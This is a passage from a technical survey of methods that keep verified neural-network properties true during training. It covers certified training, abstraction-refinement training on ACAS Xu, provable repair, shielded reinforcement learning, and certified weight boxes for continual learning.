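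Most of the published results also overstate how well these methods do on new images, because researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues also chose settings this way, to keep their results comparable, but then repeated their search for CIFAR-10 settings with separate validation images. The resulting networks were almost always worse on the test set.

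### Larger images, other networks and text

The largest dataset with published certificates of this kind is ImageNet64, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. De Palma's CC-Dist network, a slightly enlarged CNN7, reached 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one step. Gowal and co-authors' IBP method had reached 16.0% and 6.1%. Despite this improvement, the verifier still cannot certify a correct answer for about six images in seven.

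Certificates cover most of the test images only on smaller problems, the hardest of which in the table is CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Networks larger than the standard CNN7 also give useful certificates in that setting. In a preliminary comparison of architectures, Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider CNN7 offered very strong trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, although some of the best trade-offs came from the standard CNN7. De Palma trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 that reached 74.0% clean and 53.6% certified accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CNN7, because the slow verifier did not support the residual network and De Palma had to use a fast one.

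The method has also been slow to spread to other architectures. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, notes that until very recently bound-based training worked for few kinds of network, and that activation functions other than ReLU were a particular obstacle. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies IBP training to Mamba, an architecture that reads text by updating an internal state word by word. The network had to classify documents in which an attacker may replace words with synonyms. It reached 61.7% clean accuracy and 47.6% certified accuracy, below the target set before the experiment. This is evidence that sound bounds can work for text, but classifying a document is a much narrower task than generating one.

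### Between the first update and the last

None of these methods makes the property an invariant. A network with random starting weights usually violates the specification, so initiation fails. Consecution also fails because the update rule allows steps that leave the set of acceptable weights.

A training step can break the property under a DL2 penalty because the penalty and its gradient are both zero wherever the property holds. Take the loss ½(w − 2)² again, with the requirement w ≤ 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. At w = 0.95 the penalty has no effect, however large its weight, and the next step moves w to 1.055. The penalty affects the updates only after w has passed 1. A Lagrange multiplier can still be positive inside the allowed region, but it may be too small to prevent the violation, as in the earlier example.

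For much of the run, certified training optimises for a weaker property than the one it is meant to achieve. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 train for 160 passes through the data. The first pass uses the ordinary loss, then ε rises until it reaches its target about halfway through the run. After that, each step lowers the loss on one batch of 128 images and may invalidate the certificates of other images. With pure IBP training, computing the loss can also certify images in the current batch, but those certificates apply to the weights before the update.

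Verifying the network again after each update would restore the guarantee but take far too long. Training one of De Palma's CC-Dist networks at 2/255 took about four and a half hours on a single GPU, and the estimated time to verify it on the 10,000 test images was about 30 hours. The run makes roughly 62,500 updates, so repeating the full verification after each one would take more than 200 years.

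## Experiments with a verifier inside the training loop

Calling a verifier during training is practical only if each call takes little computation. Most experiments therefore use networks with a few thousand weights, or verify only a simple part of a larger system. Depending on the experiment, the training program uses the verifier's result to choose training inputs, decide when to stop, correct the weights, or override a controller's proposed action.

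### The ACAS Xu benchmark

ACAS Xu selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

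Researchers have written ten exact properties for the system, and each network must meet some of them. One requires "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 45 original networks, 36 violate at least one of their properties, so the benchmark contains real faults in networks that a verifier can check.

### Splitting the inputs until the proof succeeds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained ACAS Xu networks until a sound bound ruled out any violation of the specified properties. These properties cover large ranges of inputs, where bounds are loose, so ART (abstraction refinement-guided training) cuts the ranges into smaller boxes as training proceeds.

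Their introductory example is a network that takes an object's speed v and angle θ and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". "Report" must score higher whenever v is in [0, 5] and θ is in [0.5, 2.5]. With the starting weights, IBP gives an upper bound of 11.875 on how far "ignore" can lead, although the true maximum is 6.375. Splitting each range in half gives four boxes, and the largest bound among them is 9.125. The gradient of this tighter bound is a better guide to how the weights should change.

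Each round of ART has four steps:

1. Bound the worst violation on every box and add up the results. Compute the ordinary loss on the training data as well.
2. Stop if the total violation is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
4. Pick the boxes with the largest violations (up to 200 in the ACAS Xu experiments) and halve each one along the input that seems most likely to reduce the violation.

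In the example, training stopped after 11 rounds with 76 boxes. For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues replaced IBP with DeepPoly, a tighter method similar to CROWN. Such bounds can be hard to train with, but splitting probably helps, because fewer ReLU units are undecided on a small box.

ART made all 36 faulty networks provably safe, in about 69 seconds each on average. The original training data were not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled inputs at random and used the original networks' answers as labels. The repaired networks' answers matched these labels on 96.1% of test inputs on average and 90.4% in the worst case. Some mismatch is desirable, since some of the original answers were unsafe. The nine networks that were already safe give a fairer measure of unwanted changes. After ART, their answers matched the original ones on 96.3% of inputs, so making the proof succeed changed nearly 4%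 of the answers.

Without splitting, training reached a proof for 94.4% of the faulty networks and 88.9% of the safe ones. Training on counterexamples did much worse. Lin and colleagues tried it on eight of the networks, adding every counterexample that an external verifier found to the training data, and most of the networks still violated their properties when progress stopped. ART also left some properties unproved. On a vehicle collision prediction task, it proved 481 of 500 properties, up from 328 for the original network, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

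As with certified training, ART's guarantee applies only to the final weights.

### Learning within the safe weights

Because ART allows the network to be unsafe until training ends, it cannot show whether a network confined to safe weights would still learn. Kheterpal and Jeannin planned to study this on ACAS Xu by comparing three strategies. The first adds a penalty for the distance between the network's advisory regions and regions already known to be safe. The second, the exploration budget, allows unsafe weights for a limited number of iterations. The third uses a verifier to compute the set of possible outputs after an update, then changes the final layer's weights to move that set into the safe range.

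Only this last strategy could keep the property true after every update. If an output must stay at or below 1 and the verifier bounds it by 1.3, lowering the final layer's constant by 0.3 restores the property. But this also lowers the output for every input, including those the property doesn't cover, and the next gradient step may undo the change.

Such corrections also interfere with the optimiser. Momentum still includes gradients from before the correction and may push the weights back towards the unsafe region, so Kheterpal and Jeannin intended to test whether resetting it helps. They proposed to compare the final loss with that of an unconstrained network, and to measure the number of properties proved and the training time, but their paper reports no results.

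### Provable repair

A more careful correction would change the weights as little as possible. PRDNN, the method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), finds the smallest change to a single layer that makes the correction.

The weights of a ReLU unit determine both when the unit is on and what it outputs when it is. Changing one weight can therefore switch units on or off, which makes the effect on the output hard to predict. PRDNN avoids this by using two copies of the network. The original stays fixed and determines which units are on. Repairs change only the second copy, which computes the values. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on the weights of the chosen layer, so linear programming can find the smallest change to those weights that repairs the network, or prove that no such change exists. In one example, changing a weight by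 Δ makes the output at x = 0.5 equal to −0.5 − 0.5Δ. The output there must lie between −1 and −0.8, so the smallest repair is Δ = 0.6.

The method can also handle infinitely many inputs. The repair doesn't move the borders between the network's linear regions, and the network stays linear within each region. So if all corners of a region meet a linear specification, every point inside it does too.

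Finding all the regions is the bottleneck. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, the available program could do this only for two-dimensional sets of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired one ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices through its five-dimensional input space, which took 21 seconds. The proof covers only those slices. Elsewhere, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations. It introduced no errors on 5,466 test points that had been correct, whereas ordinary fine-tuning introduced 650 and had not finished after 78 minutes.

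Repair scales further when the specification is a finite list of inputs. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, correctly classified only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs. In eight and a half minutes, PRDNN found a repair that classified all of them correctly but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected them all but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13 points.

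The result needs both copies of the network unless the repair is confined to the last layer. APRNN, which Zhe Tao and co-authors published in 2023, preserves the original architecture. Kheterpal and Jeannin note that both tools limit the number of input dimensions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, which can repair whole linear regions of a digit classifier with 784 inputs.

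These methods start from a trained network and fix it once. To keep a property true throughout training, a developer would have to repeat the repair after each update, and 10,000 repairs at 21 seconds each would take about two and a half days. A repair can also break a property it was not designed to preserve. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) addresses this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by requiring proof that each edit removes one skill throughout a box of inputs and proof that it preserves another on that skill's own inputs.

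### Verifying only a simple part of the network

Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to design the network so that the proof doesn't depend on its complicated part. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) starts with an arbitrary network, the backbone, which turns the input into a list of numbers z. Two much simpler functions compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and the network clips z to these limits. A linear last layer then produces the output.

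Suppose z is a single number with limits 0 and 1, and the last layer computes 3z − 1. The output must then lie between −1 and 2, whatever the backbone does. If the specification requires an output of at most 1, the verifier returns the counterexample z = 1. The smallest correction changes the last layer to 2.5z − 1.5, whose maximum on [0, 1] is exactly 1. The proof does not involve the backbone, so a larger backbone does not make the proof harder. However, the method may reject a safe network, because the backbone might never produce the z in the counterexample.

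Francobaldi and Lombardi find one counterexample and make one correction after every gradient step. This doesn't guarantee the property, so after training they repeat the search and correction until no counterexample remains. The process succeeded for every model they report, on tasks that included forecasting 25 time series and assigning several labels to one item. They left the effects of floating-point rounding to future work.

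They also tried editing the training labels so that they all satisfied the property. On the hardest synthetic tasks, networks trained this way still violated the property on more than half of the test inputs. Correcting each prediction afterwards guarantees the property, but made prediction up to about 8,000 times slower. The clipped network took only about twice as long as an ordinary one.

The original version handles properties of one input at a time. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2026) extends the method to properties that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity, robustness and the requirement that changing a person's recorded race barely affects the output. The original correction step was ineffective for these properties, so the new version raises a Lagrange multiplier while violations persist and, like the original, removes any remaining violations after training.

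Every reported SMiLE model finished training with a proof that its property held over the whole input space. The loss in accuracy depended on the task. One task was to recognise the digit zero when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. SMiLE's certified accuracy was 90.6%, against 99.0% for CROWN-IBP, which trains for robustness only around the training images. SMiLE took about half as long to train and needed 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

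Like ART, both versions guarantee the property only at the end of training. But if training froze the limits and the last layer after a successful proof, no later update to the backbone could break the property.

### Rechecking after a small update

A single update usually changes a network only slightly, so starting each proof from scratch seems wasteful. Incremental verification reuses parts of the previous proof. For example, if a slow verifier has divided the problem into cases, that division will often still work after the update. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites several such methods, including one by Wei and Liu for networks whose weights or inputs shift while they are in use.

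Incremental verification would have to reduce checking time enormously to make slow verifiers practical in ordinary training. Even if it were a thousand times faster, rechecking De Palma's CIFAR-10 classifier after every update would take about 78 days, while the training run itself takes under five hours.

Skipping most of the checks would reduce computation. Suppose an output must stay below 1, a proof shows that it is at most 0.8, and no update can change it by more than 0.01. The next 19 updates then need no check. This requires a sound bound on the effect of an update, and certified regions of weights are based on that idea.

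Verifiers can also contain errors. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test problems with known answers. The tests revealed a bug in one popular verifier and several problems with numerical tolerances. These faults could matter more inside a training loop than in a single check, because training searches for weights that the verifier accepts and may find some it accepts wrongly.

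### Two meanings of "invariant" in control

In feedback control, a network's input is the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and its output is an action that affects the next state. A small error can therefore grow over time, and a proof has to cover the network and the system together.

Control engineers call a set of states invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. This kind of invariance is a property of one fixed controller, whereas an invariant of training has to hold for every controller that training produces. For example, let the state be a number x, the action −kx and the next state x − kx, where k is the controller's only weight. The set [−1, 1] is invariant if k lies between 0 and 2. An update that moves k from 1.9 to 2.1 makes the set no longer invariant, because each step then multiplies the distance from zero by 1.1.

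A related way to prove that a system settles down uses a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. Any set of the form V ≤ c is then invariant. One way to find V is to alternate between a learner that proposes a function and a verifier that searches for a state where V does not decrease.

Suppose a system has two state variables, and at each step x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂. The learner looks for a value of c that makes V = x₁² + cx₂² fall from every state except the target. It first tries c = 1, and the verifier finds the state (1, 1), from which V rises from 2 to 2.5. V falls there only if c exceeds 5/3, so the learner tries 1.7. The verifier then finds (2, 3), which requires c to exceed 16/9. The learner next tries c = 2, which meets the condition, and the loop ends. Two counterexamples were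 enough here, but in general the loop may not end. When the controller is a network, its weights change along with V, and the proof covers only the final controller and the final V.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a leading verifier for control, cites a 2024 method that combines the search for such controllers with certified training and case splitting.

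### Certified invariant sets for up to 56 state variables

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train controllers for systems whose state changes continuously over time. They choose a set with flat sides and require the system's velocity to point inwards or along the side at every point on each side, so that no trajectory starting in the set can leave it. Their program bounds the velocity on all sides at once and adds a penalty to the loss for any side where the bound does not rule out an outward velocity.

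Whether a controller can make a set invariant depends on the set's shape. Suppose an object has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the controller chooses the force. The square in which both lie between −1 and 1 cannot be invariant, because at (1, 1) the object is moving out of the square and no force can stop it instantly. Requiring x₁ + x₂ to lie between −1 and 1 as well removes this corner. The velocity is then never positive on the side x₁ = 1, and a suitable force keeps the system from crossing the other sides.

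In one experiment, a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units was trained to balance a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle with three state variables, while eleven physical parameters could each be off by 2%. Training took 11 seconds, after 139 seconds of preparing the program. FI-ODE, a method based on Lyapunov functions that trains first and verifies afterwards, took 2,758 seconds, but the set of starting states from which it guaranteed safety was about 100 times as large by volume.

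In the other experiment, a row of vehicles shared one controller with three hidden layers of 32 units, or about 2,400 weights. With four vehicles (eight state variables), training took 7 seconds. With 28 vehicles (56 state variables), it took about 17 minutes, plus 8 minutes of preparation. Training produced a certificate for all five sizes that Harapanahalli and Coogan report.

Their program checks the condition in every iteration and stops as soon as it holds, so the guarantee again applies only at the end. But a full iteration, including the check, takes only about 0.01 seconds for four vehicles and 0.8 seconds for 28. A program could therefore continue training from the certified controller and reject any update that fails the check. This would make the condition an invariant and add little time to each update.

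### Safe exploration with a verified fallback

Safety after every update matters more in reinforcement learning because the controller learns by acting, so an unsafe intermediate controller can crash a real vehicle. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present Revel, a system that keeps every intermediate controller safe.

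Revel pairs the network with a simple fallback controller, or shield, and a set of states φ that the shield provably never leaves. Before each action, a monitor computes every state that the network's proposed action could lead to. If all of them lie in φ, the system carries out that action; otherwise, the shield acts.

Suppose the next state is x plus the action plus a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.1, and φ is [−1, 1]. The shield's action is −0.5x. At x = 0.8, a proposal of 0.05 leads to a state between 0.75 and 0.95, so the monitor accepts it. A proposal of 0.3 could lead to 1.2, so the shield acts instead and brings the state to between 0.3 and 0.5. The combined controller is safe for any network weights, so gradient updates need no verification.

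However, a fixed shield can limit learning. When the shield acts, the result doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the network learns nothing from that action. Revel therefore replaces the shield five times during a run. Each new shield imitates the improved controller, and Revel verifies it before use.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks, such as following another car and steering a robot around an obstacle. Two standard methods without such proofs each violated the safety rules on eight of the tasks. One of them, designed for safe learning, averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum swing-up task. Revel matched or beat the final performance of the other standard method on seven tasks. It also did better than a fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on two. The comparison with the fixed shield is some evidence for Kheterpal and Jeannin's worry, since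 a safety restriction that never adapts can prevent a controller from improving.

A run took between 19 minutes and nearly nine hours. Revel spent most of this time finding and verifying shields, except on two tasks with simple safety rules. The guarantee covers a fixed number of time steps. It depends on a safe initial shield and a hand-written model of the worst the environment can do. If the real system behaves worse than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply.

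Verifying the networks themselves would not have been feasible. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers failed to verify even one network from their tasks within half an hour. The shields are easier to verify because they consist of linear pieces with few weights. To train a piece, Revel computes a range for each weight such that every combination within the ranges is safe. It then takes a gradient step, moves the weights back into the ranges if necessary, and computes new ranges around the result. If the ranges are wider than the step, the safety requirement does not restrict that step.

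## Experiments that confine updates to a certified region of weights

Revel computes new safe ranges for its shield's weights after every gradient step. If such ranges are wide enough, a developer can compute them once, before training starts, and then make thousands of updates inside them without running the verifier again.

This approach maintains a behavioural property by using a loop invariant, which is that the weights lie in the certified region. They start there, and if every update ends with a projection back into the region, they are also there after each update, whatever the optimiser, loss or new data. Every network in the region has the property, so the property holds after every update.

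Such a guarantee would be useful because even harmless training data can weaken a language model's safety behaviour, as several studies cited in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could let others fine-tune a model inside a certified region. They also point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that permit planned updates if developers can show in advance that the updates are safe.

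### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the certified region a locally invariant domain (LID). It is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ scores the network's answer on an input x with label y, and lower scores are better. The average is over the data distribution of the task the network has already learned. The aim is to find the largest LID, because a larger one leaves more room for learning.

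Finding the largest safe region is intractable if the region can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. For example, the network f(x) = abx with a = b = 1 outputs 1 at x = 1. If that output must stay between 0.8 and 1.25, the box that keeps both weights in [0.9, 1.1] is safe, because the output then lies between 0.81 and 1.21. When an update leaves the box, projection moves the weights to the nearest point in it. This only requires moving each weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit, which is called clamping. A proposed update to (1.3, 1.05) therefore becomes (1.1, 1.05), where the output is 1.155.

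The box leaves out many safe weights. For example, (2, 0.5) gives the same function as (1, 1), but training can never reach it.

### Computing the box

Starting from the trained network, the program computes a sound bound on the worst score in the box by applying IBP to the weights, whereas certified training applies it to the inputs. The input x is a fixed image or text, and every weight is an interval. From the second layer on, both the weights and the values they act on can vary, so the program has to multiply intervals by intervals. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four endpoint products. If a weight lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and the value entering it in [1.8, 2.2], the result lies in [−0.22, 0.22]. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

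The program then enlarges the box by gradient steps on a Lagrangian:

size of the box + λ(δ − IBP's bound on the average score)

The program adjusts the multiplier λ as in other Lagrangian training. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so this stage instead uses the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Neither the substitute score nor the Lagrangian guarantees that the resulting box is safe, so the program finishes by computing a separate certificate based on true accuracy. For each example, it compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for each other class, and counts the example as correct only if the correct class's score is still higher.

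In one run of 1,000 steps, the box kept growing, but the smaller boxes from early in the run gave the best accuracy on the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues infer that the later growth goes mostly to weights with little effect on the output, while the weights that matter for the next task get very small intervals. Their program therefore saves boxes during training, certifies each one, and can choose the one in which the new task's loss is lowest.

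When the network learns several tasks in a row, its weights must stay in the intersection of all the tasks' boxes, which can only shrink as tasks are added. If the developer has kept some old data, the program can instead compute a new box around the current weights, which may leave more room for learning.

### What the certificate covers

The LID definition concerns an average over a data distribution, but the program can compute it only over a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true average exceeds the average over N independent examples by at most √(log(1/β)/(2N)). With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this bound is 0.039, so a box with a worst-case error rate of 8% on the sample has a true error rate of at most 11.9%, with 95% confidence.

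This calculation requires examples that were not used to choose the box. If the program enlarges the box until a sample only just passes, that sample gives too favourable an estimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their pseudocode uses one dataset both to train the network and to compute the box. A strict guarantee would need a fresh sample for the final certificate.

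Even a strict guarantee of 90% accuracy allows errors on one input in ten, possibly including the inputs that matter most. IBP gives a stronger result for the sample itself because it checks each example against the whole box, so any example that passes will keep its correct answer after every update. But the proof covers only that exact input, not a slightly altered copy. In principle, the program could also treat the inputs as intervals and so cover a whole set of them, but the bounds would be looser.

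### How much can the network still learn?

The image experiments split a dataset into five tasks with two classes each. In the task-incremental setting, the network is given the pair of classes an image comes from. In the domain-incremental setting, it assigns the same two labels in every task, such as odd and even for digits. In the class-incremental setting, which is the hardest, it chooses among all the classes seen so far.

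Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer on the handwritten digits of Split-MNIST, confining all its weights to a box. They report that in the task-incremental setting the network learned new digits and retained the old ones. In the class-incremental setting, its average accuracy was competitive with that of methods without guarantees.

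However, average accuracy can hide a failure to learn. In a separate class-incremental test with two tasks, a network confined to the basic box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. If it kept perfect accuracy on the first, its average would be 60%, higher than the 50% of a network that learns the second task perfectly but completely forgets the first. One reason for the poor result may be that a network trained on two digits predicts one of them with very high confidence for every image, so its weights have to move far before it can predict any other digit.

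Choosing which weights may change helps a lot if some data from the next task are available in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated each weight's importance for the new task, froze the least important 82.5% and enlarged the box only for the rest. Accuracy on the second task rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 18 points over 15 runs. Without future data, the best result was about 39%, from freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the old task. In both cases the guarantee holds for any later data, but how much the network can learn from those data depends heavily on predicting them.

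The extra computation is modest at this scale. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary SGD. Computing the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

The Split-CIFAR experiment used a ResNet18 that was trained on the first pair of CIFAR-10 classes and then frozen except for its final linear layer, although an appendix describes the trainable part as a small multilayer network. A linear layer from ResNet18's 512 features to ten classes has 5,130 weights, out of about 11 million in the network. In the domain-incremental setting, where the task was to decide whether an image showed an animal, the method was consistently more accurate than its competitors. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the competitors achieved without a guarantee.

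### Nested boxes in InterContiNet

The idea of confining training to certified boxes goes back to InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. After each task, it computes a smaller box inside the previous one. It keeps the weights in the box by construction, using a tanh formula that Liu and colleagues later used for their rounding intervals.

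InterContiNet starts with the largest box that the earlier tasks allow and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. In one example, the network reached 95.3% on its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task's training data could never fall below about 90.5%.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent after all five tasks. "Learning without Forgetting" trains the network to keep giving its old outputs, but without guarantees. Training on "all data at once" removes the problem of forgetting.

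| Dataset and setting | Ordinary SGD | InterContiNet | Learning without Forgetting | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, task | 96.3 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Split-MNIST, domain | 64.6 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 99.0 |
| Split-MNIST, class | 19.0 | 40.7 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, task | 64.7 | 72.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, domain | 69.2 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, class | 15.6 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 82.7 |

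The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks used AlexNet, an older convolutional design. The guarantee on CIFAR-10 was almost worthless because the chosen fraction of 10% limited guaranteed accuracy to 10%, whereas guessing between two classes gives 50%.

Actual accuracy can be far higher than the guarantee. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even when the guaranteed accuracy was only 5%. But Wołczyk and colleagues warn that further training could reduce the actual accuracy.

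Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for seeking any valid box instead of a large one, and for numerical instability. The learning rates for the box's radii ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ across the experiments. In their Split-MNIST timing test, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, 52 of them to compute the box. A successor, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the weight intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not compare their method with HINT, because it places no hard limits on the second network's updates and so is not strictly sound.

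Batch normalisation causes another difficulty for InterContiNet, because the averages that batch normalisation uses can change as new data arrive. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore used networks without it. Freezing the lower part of a ResNet18, including its averages, avoids the problem.

### Classifiers on top of language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied LIDs to text. They used five language models, including OpenAI's 3-large and Voyage-3, to convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings. They trained only a linear layer, which classified the embeddings.

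They trained this layer to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They then computed a box that protected macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and updated the layer on each of five other datasets. The boxes gave non-trivial lower limits on Jigsaw accuracy. Accuracy on the new datasets sometimes fell slightly, but in some cases matched or exceeded that of a comparison model trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but provides no guarantee.

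A second experiment started with a classifier that labelled English texts as negative, neutral or positive, and updated it on other languages. The guarantees were again non-trivial, and with three of the embedding models, accuracy on the new languages was comparable to EWC's.

These are the easiest cases for IBP. With a fixed embedding and a single linear layer, each weight affects only one class score, so IBP's bounds for each text are exact. The averaged bound over many texts can still be too pessimistic, because the worst-case weights can differ from text to text. The experiments show that certified updates can be useful for a classifier with a few thousand weights. They don't test whether a language model can safely change its own weights, or whether a guarantee can cover the text it generates.

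### Protecting behaviour on whole sets of inputs

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, protect properties that cover infinitely many inputs. Their certificate gives a range for each neuron's value rather than a box of weights. The property is proved if the ranges at each layer guarantee those at the next and the last layer's ranges imply the property. The weights may change as long as these conditions still hold.

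Their program adds a few training examples from the protected input sets and penalises values outside the certified ranges. After each pass through the new data, it checks the certificates. If one fails, the program tries to verify the property again, and if that also fails, it adjusts the biases. Suppose a neuron must stay in [−1, 2] and its weighted inputs now range over [0, 2]. Any bias between −1 and 0 restores the certificate, and the program picks −0.5.

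Pham and Sun began with 42 ACAS Xu networks that provably met the rule against advising "clear of conflict". After ordinary retraining, 37 still met the rule. After retraining with the certificates, all 42 did, and average accuracy was about the same. The method also preserved all 25 robustness properties on MNIST and all 25 on CIFAR-10, where ordinary retraining preserved none.

Most of the protection came from the added examples. On their own, they preserved all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 properties and left only one ACAS Xu network to repair. That repair lowered the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

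A certificate guarantees only the properties it specifies. In another test, an MNIST network learned two digits at a time over five rounds. All 25 properties from the first round still held, but average accuracy fell to 34.2%, and the network no longer classified any images of the digits 2 to 7 correctly.

This method also doesn't keep the properties true after every update, because it checks them only after each pass and drops any certificate it cannot repair. The computation it needs depends on the verifier, which Pham and Sun identify as the limit on network size. Their largest network had about 4,600 neurons.

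For small problems, a weight box can protect every relevant input. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computed boxes for networks that steer an agent through grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The program lists every position where some move is unsafe and certifies that the network's preferred move is safe at all of them. The holes then move for the new task, and the network must learn new routes while staying safe on the old map.

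On a 4×4 grid, the network was safe at 88% of these positions after ordinary retraining, but in only 10% of its attempts at the old task. With EWC, the figures were 94% and 60%. SafeAdapt kept both at 100%, and all three methods solved the new task every time. On an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt remained fully safe but did slightly worse on the new task.

SafeAdapt's safety guarantee did not preserve performance on the old task. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the old-task reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary retraining. The proof also requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its preferred action.

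### Why depth hurts

Suppose a network multiplies its input by L weights in turn, each somewhere in [0.9, 1.1]. With L = 2, the product of the weights lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a width of 0.40. With L = 10, it lies between 0.35 and 2.59, a width of about 2.25. To keep the width at 0.40 with ten weights, each weight must stay within about 0.02 of 1, instead of 0.1.

In this chain, the weights in every layer matter equally. In wide networks, early layers do worse because of how IBP adds up uncertainty. Suppose every layer is an orthogonal 100×100 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, with no ReLU. If the weight intervals in the first layer let each of its outputs vary by ±0.001, IBP adds 100 of these variations, each multiplied by 0.1, and allows ±0.01 at the next layer. After two more layers it allows ±1. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so if the later weights are fixed, the true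 variation of any output is at most ±0.01. If the last layer's outputs varied by ±0.001 instead, that variation would not grow, because no layers follow.

This is an example of the wrapping effect. At each layer, IBP encloses the possible values in a new box, which also contains many impossible values, and the next layer enlarges that box. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) found that the effect makes IBP's bounds much too wide even in networks without non-linear activations.

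Bounds are exact only when the weights meet strict conditions. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) considers two linear layers whose weight matrices multiply to give a d×d matrix. For IBP to be exact on every box of inputs, a designer can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the product's d² entries, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100.

A program that enlarges a weight box therefore gains more by widening intervals in late layers than in early ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in sufficiently deep networks the early layers can become effectively "frozen", with little or no room to change. The network can then learn few new features, though it can still learn new ways to combine its existing ones.

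They nevertheless state that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models, because it doesn't depend on how the original network was trained. This is reasonable in terms of computation, since computing the bounds takes only a few times as much work as running the network, and clamping takes little computation. But low computation doesn't show that the box would leave a large model room to learn. The only network in their experiments with all its weights in a box had three layers and fewer than 100,000 weights. In all the experiments with larger models, the box covered only the classifier at the end.

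A large model's weights can be confined to boxes, as Liu and colleagues did with language models, but their boxes preserve the released codes and not the models' behaviour.

Freezing the weights that matter most to safety might let the other weights change more freely, but finding those weights reliably is difficult. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested four methods for locating such "safety regions" in language models. The methods identified different regions when given different datasets, and the overlap between those regions did not converge.

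Tighter bounds would also help. Anisimov and colleagues note that CROWN could replace IBP, though it requires more computation. Tighter bounds could remove the hundredfold overestimate in the orthogonal example, but they could not reduce the width of 2.25 in the chain of ten weights, because that range is already exact.

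## Guarantees that cover every possible training run

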